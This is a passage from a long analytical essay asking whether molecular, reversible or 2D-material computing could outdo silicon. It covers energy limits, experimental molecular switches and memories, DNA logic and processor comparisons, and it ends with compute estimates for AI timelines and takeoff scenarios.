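When heat is the limit, the number of switching events per second depends on the energy of each event, not on the size of the switch. According to Zhirnov's slides, the transistors that the industry then planned for 2016 would use about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per event. With cooling of 400 watts per square centimetre, each square centimetre of them could switch 2 × 10²⁰ times per second. Switches at the Landauer limit could switch 1.4 × 10²³ times, 700 times as many, but they would be wrong half the time. At 100 kT, which Mamaluy and colleagues consider the practical minimum for reliable logic, the gain shrinks to about fivefold, and silicon transistors might eventually reach that energy too.

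Zhirnov thought the best size for an electronic switch was between 5 and 50 nanometres, depending on how designers balance speed against density, and that silicon could probably reach it. This is a good argument against expecting much from a molecular transistor that works like an ordinary one.

But the argument assumes that the switches move electrons, lie in a flat, densely packed layer, and lose all their switching energy as heat. Without the last assumption, the result changes completely. Zhirnov and colleagues themselves recommended research into other physical mechanisms.

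### Moving an electron gently

The electrical engineer Craig Lent and his colleagues at Notre Dame agreed that heat was the central problem. They calculated in *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata* (Lent, Liu and Lu, 2006) that a layer of one-nanometre devices running at 100 gigahertz would give off 160 kilowatts per square centimetre if each device lost just 0.1 electronvolts per cycle. But they denied that a switch has to lose the energy of its barrier.

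One example is a quantum-dot cellular automaton, a grid of cells through which no current flows. Each cell has two mobile electrons and six "dots" where they can settle. The electrons repel each other, so they settle in opposite corners. One diagonal represents a 1 and the other a 0. When both electrons are in the middle dots, the cell is in a null state and holds no information.

Wires buried under the cells produce a slowly changing electric field that acts as a clock. As the field pushes a cell's electrons out of the middle, the charges in the neighbouring cell steer them into the matching corners, which copies the bit. A cell where three lines meet takes the majority value of the three. Fixing one of the three inputs at 1 turns this into an OR gate, which outputs a 1 if either of the other inputs is 1.

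The clock lowers the barrier before the electron moves and raises it afterwards, so the electron never drops from a high energy to a low one. The physicist Rolf Landauer, after whom the limit is named, had shown that such a switch can lose arbitrarily little energy if it moves slowly enough and erases no information.

An OR gate normally erases information. If its inputs are 0 and 1, its output is 1, and once the clock clears the input cells there is no record of which input was 0. Lent and colleagues calculated that this erasure loses about 0.19 electronvolts, roughly ten times the Landauer limit.

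They then changed only the timing, using what they call Bennett clocking, after the physicist Charles Bennett. The clock holds every intermediate result in place until the answer has moved to the next block of cells. It then clears the block in reverse order, so that each cell returns to null while its neighbour still holds a copy of its bit. With the same layout, the OR gate now loses much less energy than the Landauer limit, even at 100 gigahertz.

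Bennett clocking at least doubles the length of each cycle, and a block can work on only one calculation at a time. The original inputs must still be stored or erased, and erasing them dissipates the usual kT ln 2 per bit. These results are also calculations for idealised cells, so they show what physics permits but not whether anyone can build it.

Lent and colleagues also rejected the minimum size of 1.5 nanometres. If a designer halves the distance between the wells and makes the barrier four times as high, the equations of quantum mechanics predict the same behaviour at the smaller size. Chemists had already made two-state molecules in which the charge moves only 0.6 nanometres. Designers can't go much smaller because they have nothing finer than atoms to build with.

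### The exchange of 2007

Zhirnov and Cavin (2007), in *Comment on 'Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata'*, replied that raising or lowering an energy barrier always produces heat, because it moves charge through a circuit and every circuit has some resistance. They wrote that calling this resistance unimportant "flies in the face of physics and our experience!" They also defended their formula for the size of a switch, pointing out that E is the electron's kinetic energy, which must be less than the barrier's height.

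Lent answered that resistive losses are "inevitable but not fundamental", like friction in a heat engine. Every engine loses some energy to friction, but engineers can keep reducing it, whereas no engine can exceed the efficiency that thermodynamics allows.

A simple circuit shows why Lent was right about energy. Suppose that a steady current charges a capacitance C to a voltage V through a resistance R, and takes a time T to do it. The current is CV/T, and the heat is:

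(CV/T)² × R × T = CV² × (RC/T)

An ordinary chip applies the full voltage at once, so it loses ½CV². If charging takes 100 times RC, the loss is a fiftieth of that. Zhirnov and Cavin were right that the loss never reaches zero, but it keeps falling as the charging time increases, so it has no fixed minimum.

Their formula for size has a related weakness, because it gives 1.5 nanometres only for a barrier of kT ln 2. A higher barrier allows a smaller switch. Zhirnov and colleagues noted this in 2003 but objected that higher barriers would produce even more heat. That objection is much weaker if a switch can recover most of its energy.

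Lent thought transistor circuits might have to run too slowly for most uses. Some molecules can switch in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, so a molecular circuit could change state gradually relative to that time and still run very fast.

### Computing without erasing

Bennett clocking is one form of reversible computing, in which every step can also run backwards. An ordinary AND gate outputs a 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 doesn't reveal the inputs, because three of the four possible pairs produce it. IEEE's *Reversible Computing* uses this kind of gate to show how ordinary logic discards information.

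A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. One such gate takes three inputs, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original values.

A long calculation built this way leaves many intermediate results, and erasing them would use as much energy as ordinary computing. The computer instead runs forwards, copies the answer, and runs backwards to clear everything else. This roughly doubles the number of steps and requires more circuitry. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for converting ordinary circuits into reversible ones, lists extra signal lines, unwanted outputs and the circuitry for running backwards as overheads. It describes the trade-off between speed and energy as "roughly one for one".

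The computer scientist Michael Frank has long argued that computing without erasing bits is the only way to keep improving energy efficiency indefinitely. He calculated in *A Technology-Independent Model for Nanoscale Logic Devices* that a 100-watt computer at room temperature that erases a bit with every operation can perform at most about 3 × 10²² bit operations per second. The limit is the same whether the computer uses silicon, nanotubes, light or single molecules. A molecular computer that erases bits could get closer to the limit than today's chips do, but could not exceed it.

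Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire Computing, a London company that designs reversible chips, told FirstPrinciples that halving a reversible chip's clock rate cuts its power use to a quarter. Each operation takes half as much energy, and the chip performs half as many operations per second. Two half-speed chips can do the work of one full-speed chip on half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) adds that the cooler chips can sit closer together, which saves time and energy when they exchange data. Using many slower chips suits AI, whose calculations already run on many processors at once.

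But the buyer has to pay for the second chip. Five years of electricity for an H100 costs only about a tenth as much as the chip. If H100s were reversible, running two at half speed would save about $1,500 in electricity and cost an extra $30,000 in hardware. The trade makes sense only if chips become far cheaper, or if developers can't get more power at any reasonable price.

Leakage also limits how much energy a circuit can save by running slowly. The resistive loss per operation falls as the clock slows, but idle transistors leak for longer during each operation, so the total loss is lowest at some intermediate speed. Designers can reduce leakage by storing each bit with more energy, since in Frank's model leakage falls exponentially as that energy rises. A reversible chip could recover most of the extra energy, which an ordinary chip would waste at every switch.

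### Reversible chips made of silicon

None of this requires molecules. Frank worked on reversible silicon circuits at MIT in the 1990s, and Lent's own group later designed some too. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) wrote that engineers had known about such circuits for more than 20 years, but that slow switching and a lot of extra circuitry had kept them from wide use.

Vaire, where Frank now works, also chose silicon, using conventional CMOS rather than the superconductors, molecular machines or living cells that researchers have considered for reversible computing (Fanatical Futurist, 2025). Earley said reversible computing is "disrupting enough as it is."

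Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, combines simple reversible circuits with a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth like a pendulum. The resonator raises and lowers the supply voltage gradually and recovers part of the energy each time the voltage falls. Frank told Science News (*This experimental computer chip reuses energy*) that no earlier chip had combined reversible logic with an on-chip power supply of this kind, and that neither saves much energy without the other.

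Earley told Clarke in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that the chip used a 22-nanometre process and deliberately simple logic made up of adders and shift registers. Simulations had predicted a saving of 50 percent. Science News reported that in the August 2025 test the chip used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of an EE Times report, says that an ordinary power supply would have used 1.41 times as much energy to run the adder at 500 megahertz. That is a saving of 29 percent, which agrees with the Science News figure.

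A 30 percent saving is about what TSMC's customers get from one new generation of ordinary transistors. Vaire aims to build an AI chip nearly 4,000 times as energy-efficient as a conventional one, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*. It planned a second chip with more competitive logic, but in November 2026 its website listed no results from that chip. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, though it still had "a challenge ahead".

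Models of reversible circuits look much better than Ice River. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a modelled circuit that recycles about 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next. The circuit uses inductors that store energy in the motion of their charge carriers.

Such comparisons can overstate the advantage of reversible circuits. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) compares a design that recovers some of its energy with ordinary CMOS, assuming that every gate in both circuits switches every cycle, and acknowledges that the real advantage would be smaller. Idle gates in ordinary CMOS use almost no energy, whereas the energy-recovering gates charge one of their two outputs every cycle, whatever the data. If such a circuit used a fifth as much energy as CMOS with every gate switching, it would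 use twice as much as CMOS with the more typical tenth of its gates switching.

Silicon can therefore recover some of its switching energy, but nobody has shown that it can recover enough to pass the ceiling Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips.

### Computers made of rods and joints

Eric Drexler's mechanical nanocomputer is the most detailed early design for a molecular computer, and it too depends on reversible operation. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he described logic made from rods about a nanometre wide that slide in channels and carry small knobs. Where two rods cross, a knob on one can block a knob on the other. The machine sets the input rods first and then gently pulls the output rod, which moves only if no input knob is in the way, so an output rod that crosses several input rods performs a logical operation on all of them. The machine then resets the rods in reverse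 order, which returns most of the energy stored in its springs.

Drexler estimated that a processor with a million of these crossings would fit in a cube 400 nanometres wide, run at about 1 gigahertz and use about 60 nanowatts. That is 6 × 10⁻²³ joules per crossing per cycle, about a fiftieth of the Landauer limit. The processor would execute about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ instructions per joule, about 60 times Ho and colleagues' ceiling for FP16 operations per joule. The comparison is rough because an instruction and an FP16 operation are different units of work.

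The uncertainty relation hardly restricts such a machine, because its parts are much heavier than electrons. The formula that gives 1.5 nanometres for an electron gives 0.01 nanometres for a single carbon atom.

Heat is still a problem when molecular processors are packed densely. A cubic centimetre has room for 1.6 × 10¹³ of Drexler's processors, which would give off nearly a megawatt. He designed a cooling system of branching channels that could remove about 100 kilowatts, enough for a tenth of them. That tenth would execute about 1.7 × 10²¹ instructions per second, over a million times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. This matches the sugar-cube computer in Bostrom's nanotech-uploading argument, but the cube would use as much electricity as dozens of homes.

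Sliding rods rub against their channels, so later designers tried to avoid sliding altogether. *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018), by Ralph Merkle, Robert Freitas and colleagues, describes a computer made entirely of stiff bars connected by pivots. In a "lock", two sets of bars share a part, so moving one set keeps the other from moving. In a "balance", a bar pivots in the middle, and pushing it moves whichever end is free. Combinations of locks and balances can perform any logical operation and store the results.

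The energy estimate for these machines comes from the friction of a single joint. Hogg, Moses and Allis simulated a joint that turns on carbon-carbon bonds and found a drag coefficient of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ kg·m²/s. If the joint swings through one radian and back in 10 nanoseconds, its average speed is 2 × 10⁸ radians per second, and it loses:

2 × 10⁻³⁵ × (2 × 10⁸)² × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 8 × 10⁻²⁷ joules

The designers' estimate of about 4 × 10⁻²⁶ joules per operation at 100 megahertz is about five times as much, which is reasonable for an operation that moves several joints. That is about 1/70,000 of the Landauer limit. As with resistance, moving the joint half as fast halves the energy it loses per swing.

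A complete computer would also lose energy elsewhere, including in the mechanism that drives all the bars in step and recovers their energy, which the simulation of a single joint doesn't include. Mechanical signals are also slow because they travel no faster than sound. Sound travels about 18 micrometres per nanosecond in diamond, so a push would take more than half a microsecond to cross a centimetre. Drexler expected electronic nanocomputers to be faster, but chose a mechanical design because he could analyse it more reliably.

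The most serious objection is that nobody knows how to manufacture these machines, so they may never exist, even though the energy estimates for them are plausible. They need stiff, diamond-like parts with nearly every atom in place, and one badly placed atom could jam a mechanism. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), which reviewed Drexler's proposals, concluded that nobody could reliably predict the eventual error rates, speed or efficiency of such manufacturing.

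### What molecules could add

Silicon devices can also use reversible computing, so low energy use isn't unique to molecular ones. Molecular devices may run reversible circuits faster, as Lent argued, but this has been shown only in calculations. Stronger arguments for molecular devices are their three-dimensional density, atomic precision and possibly lower manufacturing cost.

Molecular devices could be far denser than silicon ones. An average transistor in an H100, including its share of the wiring, takes up about 10,000 square nanometres. A molecular cell might take up one square nanometre, and chemists could in principle fill a solid block with cells instead of a thin layer. Engineers can stack silicon too, but only in layers much thicker than a molecule.

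Heat determines whether anyone could use that density. Suppose a one-centimetre cube contains 10¹⁸ switches, spaced 10 nanometres apart, and each switches a billion times per second. If cooling removes 500 watts through each face, each operation can release at most 3 × 10⁻²⁴ joules, about a thousandth of the Landauer limit. Drexler's internal cooling channels would raise that to 10⁻²² joules, still about 30 times below the Landauer limit. A dense block of molecular switches would therefore have to be reversible or run very slowly. Heat matters much less for memory, which mostly sits idle, so dense molecular memory is a more modest goal than dense molecular logic.

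Atomic precision would help with variation between devices, which silicon manufacturing can reduce but not eliminate. No two transistors have exactly the same structure, and a large part of a chip's supply voltage makes up for the differences. Molecules of the same compound do have exactly the same structure, and Lent and colleagues point out that self-assembly might produce vast numbers of identical devices. Identical molecules can still behave differently if they sit at different angles or make poor contact with a wire. Lent and colleagues expected some cells to be misplaced, and suggested making each line of cells three to five cells wide so that it would still work if some were faulty.

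The cost advantage is the least certain. Molecules are cheap to make in bulk, but a computer also needs them in the right places and connected to the outside. Lent and colleagues claimed only that manufacturing costs "might also be lowered". If costs fell far enough, that would solve the main economic problem of reversible computing, because a buyer could afford to run a very large number of devices slowly.

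## How far has molecular computing been built?

Nobody has built a processor out of single-molecule switches. Researchers have made molecular diodes, a small memory and a few transistors, and other groups have used DNA to perform logic operations in a test tube. The processors that come closest to a useful computer use ordinary transistors whose channels are made of carbon nanotubes or an atomically thin crystal.

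### From a one-way molecule to a 160,000-bit memory

In 1974 Ari Aviram and Mark Ratner proposed a molecule that would act as a rectifier, a component that lets current flow in only one direction. The molecule has a donor end that gives up electrons easily and an acceptor end that takes them easily, separated by an insulating bridge. A voltage in one direction brings the energy levels of the two ends together, so electrons can tunnel from one electrode onto the acceptor, across to the donor and out to the other electrode. In the opposite direction, the levels line up only at a much higher voltage.

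*Molecular Rectification* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the rectifiers that followed by the ratio of the currents each passes in its two directions at the same voltage. For most, the ratio is still below 1,000. One device reached 100,000 in 2017, and later ones have reached a million or more, but often only under idealised conditions. Even a perfect rectifier can't amplify, so signals in a circuit made only of rectifiers get weaker at every stage.

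*Electronically Configurable Molecular-Based Logic Gates* (Collier, Wong and colleagues, 1999) describes switches made from rotaxanes, dumbbell-shaped molecules with rings trapped on the shaft. The team placed a film one molecule thick between crossed metal wires 6 and 11 micrometres wide, so each crossing contained several million molecules. Each switch started closed. At 0.7 volts or more, the molecules lost electrons and the switch opened, which cut the current by a factor of 60 to 80. The team combined several switches to form AND and OR gates, whose high outputs were about 15 and 30 times their low outputs, respectively. More than 95 percent of the devices worked, though they deteriorated in air within days. But the switches could not be closed again once opened, and the team did not build a NOT gate, which a computer also needs.

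The chemists James Heath and Fraser Stoddart then led work on a rotaxane that can switch back and forth. Its ring carries a positive charge and can sit at either of two sites on the shaft. Applying about 1.5 volts removes electrons from the ring's preferred site, which becomes positive and pushes the ring to the other site. The molecule conducts better with the ring there. The reverse voltage sends the ring back. Their groups made a 64-bit memory from such molecules in 2002, and described a much larger one in *A 160-kilobit molecular electronic memory patterned at 10¹¹ bits per square centimetre* (2007).

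The larger memory crosses 400 silicon wires with 400 titanium ones. The wires are 16 nanometres wide, their centres are 33 nanometres apart, and each of the 160,000 crossings holds about 350 molecules. The circuit is the size of a white blood cell. Its density was about what the chip industry then expected standard memory to reach by 2020.

Green reports in *Ultra-dense crossbar molecular memory circuits* that each of the team's contacts touched two to four wires, so the team tested small groups of crossings rather than single ones. It tested 128 groups, less than 1 percent of the circuit. About half showed some response, and a quarter passed, which meant that a 1 carried at least about 1.5 times as much current as a 0. The team stored the letters "CIT", for California Institute of Technology, in 24 of the 30 usable groups.

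Most of the good bits failed after about six write cycles. The ring takes milliseconds to move, around a million times as long as one clock cycle of a modern processor. A stored 1 also fades, with a median decay time of 75 minutes. Ordinary computer memory fades much faster, but circuits keep rewriting it. A bit that tolerates only six rewrites would last less than eight hours if it were rewritten every 75 minutes.

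In Scientific American's *Futuristic High-Density Molecular Memory Chip Unveiled*, Heath says his group mainly wanted "to develop a manufacturing technique that could work at molecular dimensions". The group did better at that than at storing data, since the wires looked flawless under an electron microscope. Silicon flash memory chips with hundreds of stacked layers have since reached more than 10¹² bits per square centimetre, over ten times the density of the molecular memory.

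### Did the molecules do the switching?

A volt or two across a gap one molecule wide produces a very strong electric field. The field can pull metal atoms out of an electrode until they form a thin filament across the gap, and a larger current can break the filament. An experimenter then sees two levels of conductance and may mistake them for two states of the molecule.

The ring played little part in the switches of 1999. Collier and colleagues also made devices whose molecules had two rings or none, and all of them behaved much alike. Later evidence from Hewlett-Packard, which had helped to make those switches, cast more doubt on whether the molecules themselves were switching. Stewart's *Electronic Conduction and Switching in Metal / Molecule / Metal Structures* (2005) describes devices filled with simple hydrocarbon chains, which have no ring to move, and these switched too. Each device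 contained between a thousand and ten million molecules, but most of the switching seemed to happen in one or two spots less than 30 nanometres wide. Stewart suspected that the cause was chemical reactions at the electrodes, or tiny particles that grew and dissolved. The company's researchers later built switches from titanium oxide, without organic molecules.

Stewart's devices had two metal electrodes, whereas the 2007 memory has silicon on one side. That difference seems to matter. Zhang (2011) found that chains of linked rotaxanes switched with one silicon electrode but not between two metal ones. Green gives another reason to think that the rotaxanes did the switching in the memory. Its stored bits faded in 90 minutes on average, give or take 40, compared with 58 minutes in much larger devices containing the same kind of switch. A metal filament would not be expected to fade at the rate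 at which a rotaxane's ring slides back.

Work on other molecules also provides evidence that molecular switching is real. *Molecularly inherent voltage-controlled conductance switching* reports that one molecule switched in response to voltage whether it was under a scanning tunnelling microscope, between crossed wires or beneath a magnetic bead. Heike Riel of IBM, whose team repeatedly switched a single molecule, told Chemistry World that the effect was "an inherent property of the molecule". Some of the early devices, however, would probably have switched without the molecules.

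One celebrated set of results was fraudulent. In 2001 Jan Hendrik Schön's group at Bell Labs claimed to have made a transistor from a single layer of molecules and then one from a single molecule, according to Physics World's *Molecular electronics claims called into question* (2002). A molecular transistor would have mattered more than any rotaxane switch because a transistor can amplify. Other laboratories could not reproduce Schön's work, and physicists noticed that graphs in different papers looked suspiciously alike.

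*Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) sets out the findings of a committee appointed by Bell Labs. The committee examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002). Schön had deleted his original data and had no working devices left to test. He admitted replacing some measurements with a calculated curve because he thought it looked better. The field lost what had looked like its best results, though the fraud is not evidence that such transistors are impossible.

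### One molecule between two electrodes

Genuine single-molecule transistors came later. In 2022 Norel, Rigaut and colleagues described one in which a ruthenium compound bridges two graphene electrodes above a metal gate. It carried over 1,000 times as much current when on as when off. Yang, Wang and Guo reached a ratio of about 4,800 with a ring-shaped molecule called a porphyrin and a gate made of ionic liquid, a salt that is liquid at room temperature. Each tenfold change in current took about 179 millivolts, three times the minimum for an ideal MOSFET. At that rate, the full change takes about 0.66 volts, close to the supply voltage of today's processors, so this molecule doesn't lower the voltage needed. The transistor is also slow, because ions have to move through the liquid whenever the gate voltage changes.

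Chemists have since become much better at making junctions that resemble one another. In *Atomically precise construction of uniform single-molecule junctions for molecular electronics* (2025), Li, Yin and colleagues used a hydrogen plasma to etch graphene along the lines of its crystal lattice, at about 2 nanometres a minute. This left two sharp points separated by a gap the size of a molecule, and a molecule then bonded chemically to both. Of 73 junctions, 60 (82 percent) worked, and their conductances varied by about 11 percent. No earlier method in Li and colleagues' comparison did better on either measure.

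At 82 percent, the chance that 100 junctions all work is about one in 400 million. The junctions also have no gate, and they conduct poorly. Their average resistance is about a billion ohms. A micrometre of ordinary chip wire has a capacitance of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ farads, so charging it through one of these molecules takes about:

10⁹ × 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ seconds

A 2-gigahertz processor completes 400 clock cycles in that time.

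The 2026 results still concern individual devices. In *Torque-controlled stochastic switching in single-molecule devices*, Chang, Wei and Zhao (2026) used voltage and temperature to regulate a molecule that flips at random between two states. Random flipping is of little use for ordinary logic, which has to give the same answer every time. *Memristive Switches in Rigid Conjugated Single-Molecule Junctions* (2026) reports experiments in which a flexible metal plate stretches a thin gold bridge until it snaps, leaving a gap for a molecule. The conductance figures for each of two molecules combine measurements from 5,000 such breaks, and some of the data still contained an artefact alongside the molecule's signal. A processor could not rely on such averages, because each of its switches has to work individually.

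### Logic in a test tube

The computer scientist Leonard Adleman started DNA computing in 1994 by using DNA to solve a puzzle: find a route along one-way roads that visits each of seven cities exactly once. He represented each city with a short strand of DNA and each road with another strand that held two cities together. When he mixed the strands, they joined within seconds into chains that represented a huge number of random routes. He then discarded the chains that began or ended in the wrong city, had the wrong length or missed a city. After about a week of laboratory work, the remaining chains gave the answer.

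This method tests every route at once, but it needs at least one DNA strand per route. If two roads leave every city, a 100-city puzzle has up to 2⁹⁹ candidate routes. With 20 DNA letters per city, as Adleman used, the strands for all of them would weigh about 700,000 tonnes. In 2002 his group solved a logic problem with 20 variables. Such a problem has about a million possible answers, and an ordinary computer can check them all in well under a second.

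Researchers then moved from searching to circuits, in which each reaction releases a DNA strand that serves as the input to the next. In 2011 Lulu Qian and Erik Winfree at Caltech used 130 strands to calculate the square roots of 4-bit numbers, rounded down. The reactions took hours. That year they and Jehoshua Bruck built a network of four artificial neurons that could recall a stored pattern from an incomplete version. In 2023 a Chinese group solved quadratic equations with reprogrammable circuits, using about 30 gates and 500 strands.

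By 2018 Kevin Cherry and Qian had built a DNA network that could recognise handwritten digits on a grid of 100 squares. They trained it on an ordinary computer, then built the results into the concentrations of the DNA strands. In 2025 they reported a network that learned from examples inside the test tube. Most DNA gates work only once, but also at Caltech that year, Tianqi Song and Qian designed circuits that return to their starting state when heated and cooled.

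DNA circuits are slow because strands have to drift into each other before they can react. At a typical concentration, a tenth of a millilitre contains about 6 × 10¹² copies of each strand, and even a fast reaction between two matching strands takes around ten seconds. Later gates are delayed until enough output from earlier ones has built up. Higher concentrations speed up the reactions, but they also speed up leaks, in which a gate releases its output without the right input. Some newer circuits use enzymes to work faster with fewer strands, but they still depend on molecules drifting together.

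The trillions of copies don't make up for this, because in a circuit they all perform the same operation on the same data and together give one answer. Each different operation requires a strand with a different sequence, and each new sequence can bind to the wrong partner.

Slowness matters much less in medicine. A blood sample already contains DNA, RNA and proteins, so a DNA circuit can take them as inputs without a sensor to convert them into electrical signals. It can also release a drug as its output. Yaakov Benenson, Ehud Shapiro and colleagues built a circuit that checked the activity of four genes linked to prostate cancer. If the pattern indicated disease, the circuit released a DNA strand that blocks the production of a particular protein. This took about an hour, which would be quick for a diagnosis and treatment. However, the circuit needed an enzyme that makes it hard to use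 inside human cells. Training a leading AI model takes more than 10²⁶ operations, but chemistry this slow has no plausible way to perform that many.

### Transistors in new materials

The 2019 nanotube processor and the 2025 molybdenum-disulphide processor are much closer to working computers. Both are built from field-effect transistors, the family that includes the MOSFET, with a new material in the channel.

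A group at MIT and Analog Devices built the nanotube processor, RV16X-NANO, from more than 14,000 transistors. It ran a program that printed a greeting. The main difficulty was that some nanotubes conduct like metals and never switch off. The group estimated that a large processor would need nanotubes that were 99.999999 percent semiconducting, far purer than anyone could buy. It found that favouring combinations of gates that better tolerate metallic nanotubes lowered the requirement to 99.99 percent. In 2024, researchers at Peking University used 3,000 nanotube transistors to build a small grid for multiplying matrices, the main task of an AI chip.

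Molybdenum disulphide forms a semiconducting sheet three atoms thick. In 2017, engineers built a 1-bit processor from 115 transistors made with this material. *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor based on two-dimensional semiconductors* describes a later, much larger processor, RV32-WUJI, which runs standard 32-bit instructions. It has 5,931 transistors, according to All About Industries' *2D Chip with Almost 6,000 Transistors*.

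| Processor | Channel | Transistors | Clock rate | Transistors × cycles per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RV16X-NANO (2019) | Carbon nanotubes | Over 14,000 | About 1 MHz at most | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| RV32-WUJI (2025) | Molybdenum disulphide | 5,931 | 1 kHz | 5.9 × 10⁶ |
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | Silicon | 80 billion | 1.83 GHz | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | Silicon | 336 billion | Not listed | Not calculated |

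By the crude measure in the last column, even the older H100 is about ten billion times ahead of the nanotube processor and 25 trillion times ahead of RV32-WUJI. The new chips also use a lot of energy for the computing they do. RV32-WUJI draws 0.43 milliwatts at 1,000 cycles per second, or 0.43 microjoules per cycle. Rubin can perform over six million FP4 operations with the same energy. RV32-WUJI has only n-type transistors, so many of its gates draw current even when they aren't switching. Silicon chips had the same problem before they moved to CMOS.

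*A complementary two dimensional material based one instruction set computer* describes a machine that avoids this waste by combining molybdenum disulphide with a p-type material, tungsten diselenide. Unwanted capacitance in the circuit limits it to 25 kilohertz. Smaller transistors and shorter wires should help, so these clock rates reflect laboratory equipment more than the materials. Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025) reports that the RV32-WUJI team considers its basic transistor competitive with the industry's roadmap targets.

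Between 2017 and 2025 the largest molybdenum-disulphide processors grew from 115 transistors to 5,931, a doubling every 17 months. At that pace they would reach the H100's count in about 2058. They could reach it much sooner if chipmakers used their existing factories to make them, and some engineers have begun to try this. *Integration and electrical evaluation of WS2 and MoS2 fets* reports tests from a pilot line that handles full-size wafers. All 133 of the simplest transistors worked, but a smaller share worked when the engineers added further steps, such as giving each transistor its own gate.

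### Are the obstacles matters of effort or of principle?

According to Eo (2025), molecular transistors still lack large-scale manufacture, stable contacts, efficient gates and room-temperature operation. Enough work could probably solve most of these problems, but a few are inherent in using molecules.

Contacts involve both kinds of problem. The current through a molecule depends on how its last atoms meet the electrode, and metal surfaces are irregular at that scale, so the current varies between junctions. Li and colleagues' clean graphene edges show that better chemistry can remove much of this variation, although *Engineering Molecular Rectification* (2026) notes that carbon electrodes are still not uniform over large areas. Li and colleagues' junctions have only about 1/90,000 of the conductance that quantum mechanics allows for a single electron path, which leaves room for much faster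 circuits. But Guo and colleagues point out that binding a molecule more tightly to its electrodes, which improves conduction, also blurs the energy levels that make the molecule useful as a device.

Graphene ribbons exactly 17 atoms wide are about as uniform as chemists can make them, but devices built with them still differ in resistance. *Optimized Synthesis and Device Integration of Long 17-Atom-Wide Armchair Graphene Nanoribbons* (2025) attributes this variation to the number of ribbons in each device, how they lie, and small differences between the electrodes.

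Heat sets a firmer limit. In the rotaxane Green used, about one ring in ten sits at the wrong site even when the molecule is at rest. This hardly matters with 350 molecules per bit, but a bit made of a single molecule would be wrong about a tenth of the time. Chemists could reduce these errors by designing a molecule with a larger energy difference between its two sites, but any reliable bit needs some minimum difference.

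A computer can work despite faulty components. Hewlett-Packard's silicon computer Teramac had nearly a quarter of a million hardware defects, but software found them and routed signals around them. The 2007 memory relied on the same idea. This approach works only if some reliable circuit can run the tests and store the results, and for now that circuit has to be silicon.

Wiring may be the hardest problem. A rotaxane in the 2007 memory took up less than one square nanometre, but each bit, with its share of the wires, took up about 1,100 square nanometres, so a smaller molecule would not have made the memory denser. Green's group had a way to select any one of the 400 thin wires with just nine pairs of thicker control wires, but left this circuit out because it would have made an already difficult manufacturing process harder.

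### What a useful molecular processor would have to do

A molecular processor needs a switch that works at room temperature and can drive several others through real wires. Stewart mentions circuits with molecular films that restored weakened signals, but the films may not have caused the switching. A convincing demonstration would include a second version of the circuit, made with a molecule that cannot switch, to show that this version does not work.

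A few thousand such switches would be enough for a simple processor, as RV32-WUJI shows. Anyone building one would have to make all the switches in one process and publish how many failed. The switches would also have to last much longer than those in the 2007 memory, where most bits survived about six cycles. A circuit running at just 1 megahertz completes about 3 × 10¹³ cycles in a year.

To be useful, a molecular processor would have to beat a silicon chip at some task that people care about, even after counting the energy used by wires, clock signals, error correction and any supporting silicon. A molecular memory attached to a silicon chip would have to meet a lower standard. It could be slow and contain many faulty cells, but it would have to be denser or cheaper than stacked flash.

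## How does the answer change timelines for machine intelligence?

If human-level AI required molecular computers, predicting when it will arrive would first require predicting the progress of a technology that has not yet produced a processor. If silicon is enough, the date depends on software, money and power instead. The table compares what each kind of takeoff requires with what silicon could supply. The silicon figures are based on a training run that uses 34 gigawatts, about one percent of the world's electricity, and on Ho and colleagues' estimate of the best that conventional chips can do.

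| Scenario | What it requires | What silicon could supply | Is silicon enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | A training run of 10³¹ FLOP with the methods of 2020, or perhaps 10²⁸ with those of 2026 | About 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in one run by 2030; 10³¹ in ten weeks at the ceiling | Yes for 10²⁸; for 10³¹, only with better chips or far more power |
| Takeoff led by software | Chips to run AI researchers and their experiments, but no growth in hardware | The chips already sold, equal to about 8 million brains | Yes, unless experiments hold the research back |
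| Takeoff with growing chip production | Computing that grows for as long as the takeoff lasts | 207-fold growth from efficiency and up to 100,000-fold from more chips and power | Yes, for 18 years at 2.5-fold a year or 7 years at tenfold |
| Kurzweil's computer of the 2040s | 10²⁶ operations per second for $1,000 | The speed, but at 340 gigawatts | No |

The first row uses the low end of Cotra's median estimates. Her high end was 10³⁸ FLOP, which would still be more than 10³⁵ after six years of threefold annual improvement in algorithms. Computers drawing 34 gigawatts would take almost 3,000 years to do that much computation, even at the ceiling. Silicon would clearly not be enough if AI could learn only from year-long projects.

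The power of Kurzweil's computer follows from the ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic:

10²⁶ ÷ (2.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹¹ watts, or 340 gigawatts

The machine would use a tenth of the world's electricity. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, every tenth of a second of power would cost as much as Kurzweil's price for the computer itself. A rich country could conceivably power one such machine, especially if it ran in FP4, which needs only 21 gigawatts. Silicon's power use therefore rules out Kurzweil's price much more firmly than it rules out that amount of computing.

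### Eight doublings and a factory

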